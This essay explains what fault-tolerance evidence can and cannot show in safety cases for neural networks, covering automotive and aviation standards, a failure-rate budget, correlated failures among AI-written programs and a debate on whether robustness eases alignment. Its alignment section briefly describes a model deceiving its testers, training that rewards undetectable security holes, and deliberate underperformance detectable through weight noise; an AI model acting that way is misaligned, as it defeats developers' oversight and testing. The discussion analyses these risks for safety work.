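A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An engineer writing one for a car or an aircraft may want to count a network's tolerance to damage as evidence. It can support the part of the argument about hardware that breaks, but not the part about whether the network learned the right thing.

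### Random failures and systematic faults

Random hardware failures happen when, for example, a particle flips a bit or a transistor wears out. Nobody can predict when one will occur or which car it will affect, but the rate across a large fleet is steady enough to measure. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or training. Every copy has it from the start, and it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise.

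Suppose a car's network learned to recognise pedestrians from summer photographs and fails to detect people walking in heavy snow. Every car with that network will have the same fault. Reloading the weights will restore the fault exactly, and a network that behaves the same after losing a tenth of its weights will still have it.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers to calculate a rate for random hardware failures. It requires measures to avoid and control systematic faults throughout development and use, according to the draft of its new hardware part (IEC, 2025). For software, IEC (2010) requires a specified "systematic capability", a grade of how far the development process can be trusted to keep such faults out. The second edition is still current, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

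ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. HORIBA MIRA's *Developments in ISO 26262* (2025) traces malfunctions to the same two causes, random hardware faults and systematic defects. The standard's hardware part requires engineers to evaluate how random failures could violate a safety goal. The standard excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers unsafe behaviour in a system that works as intended, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers malicious action. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from December 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) is marked for revision, and *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, a page by the consultancy Kugler Maag, gives 2027 as the earliest date for the third edition.

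The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), lists three sources of unsafe behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The missed pedestrian in snow would be an output insufficiency, a bug in the training code would be a systematic error, and a flipped weight would be a random hardware error. ISO has marked this document for revision as well.

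Aviation makes a similar distinction. Airliner designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours, but they don't put a failure rate on software. Instead, the software standard DO-178C requires more rigorous development and testing for software whose errors would have worse consequences. In 2024, the European regulator EASA published guidance on machine learning that adds "learning assurance", which covers the training data, the training process and the trained model.

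### A failure budget

Engineers count hardware failures in FIT. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. As an illustration, suppose that bit flips and similar upsets reach a car's network at a rate of 2,000 FIT, or one every 500,000 hours, after the memory has corrected what it can. Suppose also that 1 percent of them change a safety-relevant output, for instance by making a pedestrian disappear. The rate of dangerous outputs is then

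2,000 × 0.01 = 20 FIT

The target is 10 FIT, the ISO 26262 limit for its most demanding safety level. This design's failure rate is twice that limit, but would be 200 times the limit without any tolerance.

Now suppose an engineer injects 1,000 faults and none of them changes a safety-relevant output. The harmful share is then below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which gives

2,000 × 0.003 = 6 FIT

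The network meets the target and leaves 4 FIT for everything else that can cause the same hazard, such as the camera and the processor's other tasks. The margin is thin, since one harmful result in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 9.5 FIT, and two would raise it to 12.6. At 6 FIT, a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would still produce a dangerous output about every 167 days.

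Any of the following would void the calculation:

- The real upset rate is higher. At an airliner's cruising altitude, particle strikes are a few hundred times as frequent as at sea level.
- The injected faults differ from the real ones. If the memory corrects single flips, the upsets that get through mostly involve several bits, so trials with single flips test the wrong fault. Trials that change only weights also leave out wrong addresses and other faults in the surrounding program.
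- The tests use too few scenes. A flip that is harmless in all of them may still matter on tomorrow's road.
- Damage accumulates because the system rarely reloads its weights.
- Somebody has retrained or quantized the network since the trials.
- One cause produces many upsets at once, as an overheating chip might.
- An attacker chooses the bits. No failure rate describes that.

The budget also leaves out errors the network learned in training. If the intact network dangerously misjudges a scene once in a million hours, that alone is 1,000 FIT, so cutting the hardware's share from 20 to 6 FIT barely changes the risk to the people in the car.

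Engineers can estimate the hardware's share because fault injection saves so much time. At 2,000 FIT, 1,000 upsets would take 500 million hours to occur naturally. Testers have no such shortcut for learned mistakes. They can stage difficult scenes, but they don't know how often each one occurs on real roads or which ones they have failed to think of. Showing through ordinary driving that learned mistakes stay below 10 FIT would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years in one car. The fleet of a million cars would accumulate those hours in 300 days, but its customers would be the test subjects, and the count would have to restart from zero if the network were retrained.

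Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made this point about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They applied the same conclusion to systems that run several separately written programs, because experiments can't show that these programs fail independently at the low rates required.

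### Copies that fail together

In a common-mode failure, a single cause defeats several parts that were supposed to back each other up. A vote among three copies of a network can overrule an error caused by one broken chip, but it can't correct a mistake that all three copies make, such as missing a pedestrian in snow. The same is true of three copies of a conventional program.

The obvious remedy is to use different networks, or different programs, for the same job. Whether this works depends on how often they make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students at two universities write a missile-launch decision program from the same specification, without communicating, and then ran each program on a million random test cases. The individual programs were very reliable,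 but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the failures were independent.

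Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Under the specification, the programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages, written by different tools, failed on exactly the same inputs.

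Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Two better programs outvoted the rare very bad one, which had failed 10,469 times, but voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it. The 5,452 groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, which is almost the full count for that mistake.

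Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, the share would have reached about 0.95, and the vote achieved 44 percent of that possible gain. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

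Models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, while picking at random would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies, and this makes it harder to build a dependable committee from the best models available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

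In some respects, these figures overstate how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models. If 70 percent of wrong answers fall on one tempting option and 15 percent on each of the other two, even independent models would give the same wrong answer on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 54 percent, of the questions they both miss. Similarly, two forecasters who always say "50 percent" have perfectly correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common.

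For a safety case, however, it hardly matters why networks agree on a wrong answer. A vote fails when most of the networks are wrong together, whether because they learned from the same data or because the input was misleading. An engineer who claims credit for a second network therefore has to measure how often the two fail together on difficult inputs, and can't just multiply their separate failure rates.

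### Tolerance to weight noise and adversarial inputs

A network that tolerates noise on its weights may not tolerate adversarial inputs, which are designed to make an intact network fail. An example is a picture with small changes to many pixels. A single unit is enough to show why the two kinds of tolerance can differ.

Suppose the unit reads 10,000 pixels with values between −1 and 1. Its weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, and typical pictures give totals around +1 or −1, which mean yes and no. Deleting a weight changes the total by at most 0.01, so the unit tolerates damage very well. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by just 0.02 in the direction that lowers the total. The combined effect is

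10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

which turns a clear yes into a clear no. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by 0.02.

By contrast, a unit that reads a single pixel through one weight of 1 fails if that weight is deleted, but changing the pixel by 0.02 moves its total by only 0.02. In this example, spreading the total over 10,000 weights protects against lost weights but also lets an attacker combine 10,000 small pixel changes. Real networks are more complicated, and training against adversarial inputs can make them less vulnerable, but a degradation curve for damaged weights doesn't measure that vulnerability.

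High average performance does not protect a network either. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points to game-playing systems that are far better than any human but highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. These systems are undamaged, so error correction and hashes detect no fault.

### Does robustness make AI alignment easier?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems with the goals and values their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this problem extremely hard and has long argued that it calls for a security mindset. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) presents this idea through a conversation about why secure software is so hard to build. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, disagreed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*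 (2023).

Pope argues first that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to neural networks, because the networks behave so differently from secure software. Swapping neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm. Researchers can join parts of separately trained models, or add and subtract the weight changes that taught a model different tasks. Developers can double a model's size or alter the training settings, and the model usually still works. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol, by contrast, usually produces nonsense or a security hole.

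Second, Pope argues that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. Training does not adapt to defeat an alignment technique that produces a model with good values 99 percent of the time. Pope accepts that users attack models after release, and that a badly misaligned model would itself be an adversary. He doesn't claim that tolerance to damage shows that a model's values are good.

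The first part is right about much of the evidence but overstates the contrast. Deleting or swapping a language model's first layer is catastrophic, and flipping two chosen signs can be too. Pope's comparison with swapping a computer's hard drive for its processor is also unfair, because neighbouring layers have the same shape and both add to the same running total. Swapping two instructions in a program is a fairer comparison, and many random changes of that kind turned out to be harmless.

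A more serious difficulty is that tolerance preserves whatever the network has learned, good or bad. If a model has learned to deceive its testers and that tendency is spread over many weights, random damage is unlikely to remove it. Values may also be less robust than general ability, as the loss of refusals in some quantized models suggests.

The reply to Pope's second part is that a search for high scores can cause trouble even when no one is working against the developers. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives the example of a model that learns to write software. Developers reward good performance and penalise any security holes they find. A program with a hole they can't find earns the full reward, so training strengthens the habit of writing undetectable holes. This can happen although nobody wanted it and the training method has no intentions, and a more capable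 learner is more likely to find such gaps in the scoring.

The essay also describes an experiment in which a biologist repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became smaller by eating more of their eggs and larvae rather than simply breeding less.

This reply parallels the distinction between random and chosen bit flips. Pope's examples show that networks tolerate many changes that developers make without looking for failures, but not what happens when a powerful search pushes consistently towards a gap. The essay, however, doesn't show how often ordinary training finds a harmful gap, and Pope's point that training doesn't adapt to defeat its developers still holds. The main disagreement is over what share of realistic training methods and data would produce a misaligned model. Experiments that damage finished models can't answer that question, because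 it is about training.

Pope also suggests that a technique with 99 percent success could approach 100 percent if models from several training runs checked each other. If three runs failed independently, all three would fail together only once in a million times. If the 1 percent comes from a flaw in the technique or the shared data, all three could fail together almost 1 percent of the time. The results on AI-written programs are a reason to expect a rate between these two, though they concern programming errors, not values.

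Damage experiments can still test whether refusals and other safeguards survive damage, and whether these safeguards depend on a few weights. If adding noise to the weights raised a model's test score, that would be a reason to suspect the intact model was deliberately underperforming. But two models with different goals can behave identically in every test, intact or damaged, so a smooth degradation curve is no evidence that a model's goals are good.

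### A checklist for the safety case

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Random upsets cause fewer than a stated number of dangerous outputs | the upset rate for this hardware and location; injected faults that match it; varied scenes | the effect of faults outside the fault model |
| No single weight or bit can bring the network down | a targeted search, then injection of the faults that the number format allows | damage that needs several weights together |
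| A second copy covers a broken chip | separate memory and power; a test with one copy disabled | anything both copies learned wrongly |
| Two different networks seldom fail together | joint failures counted on difficult inputs | rare joint failures, and inputs unlike the tests |
| The intact network does its job safely | checks on data and training; tests in common and rare conditions; monitoring after release | failure rates too low to measure before release |
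| The network withstands adversarial inputs | attacks by skilled testers who know its weights and defences | attacks that nobody has tried |
| The model has the goals its developers intended | tests of behaviour, study of its internal workings, records of its training | its behaviour in situations unlike the tests |
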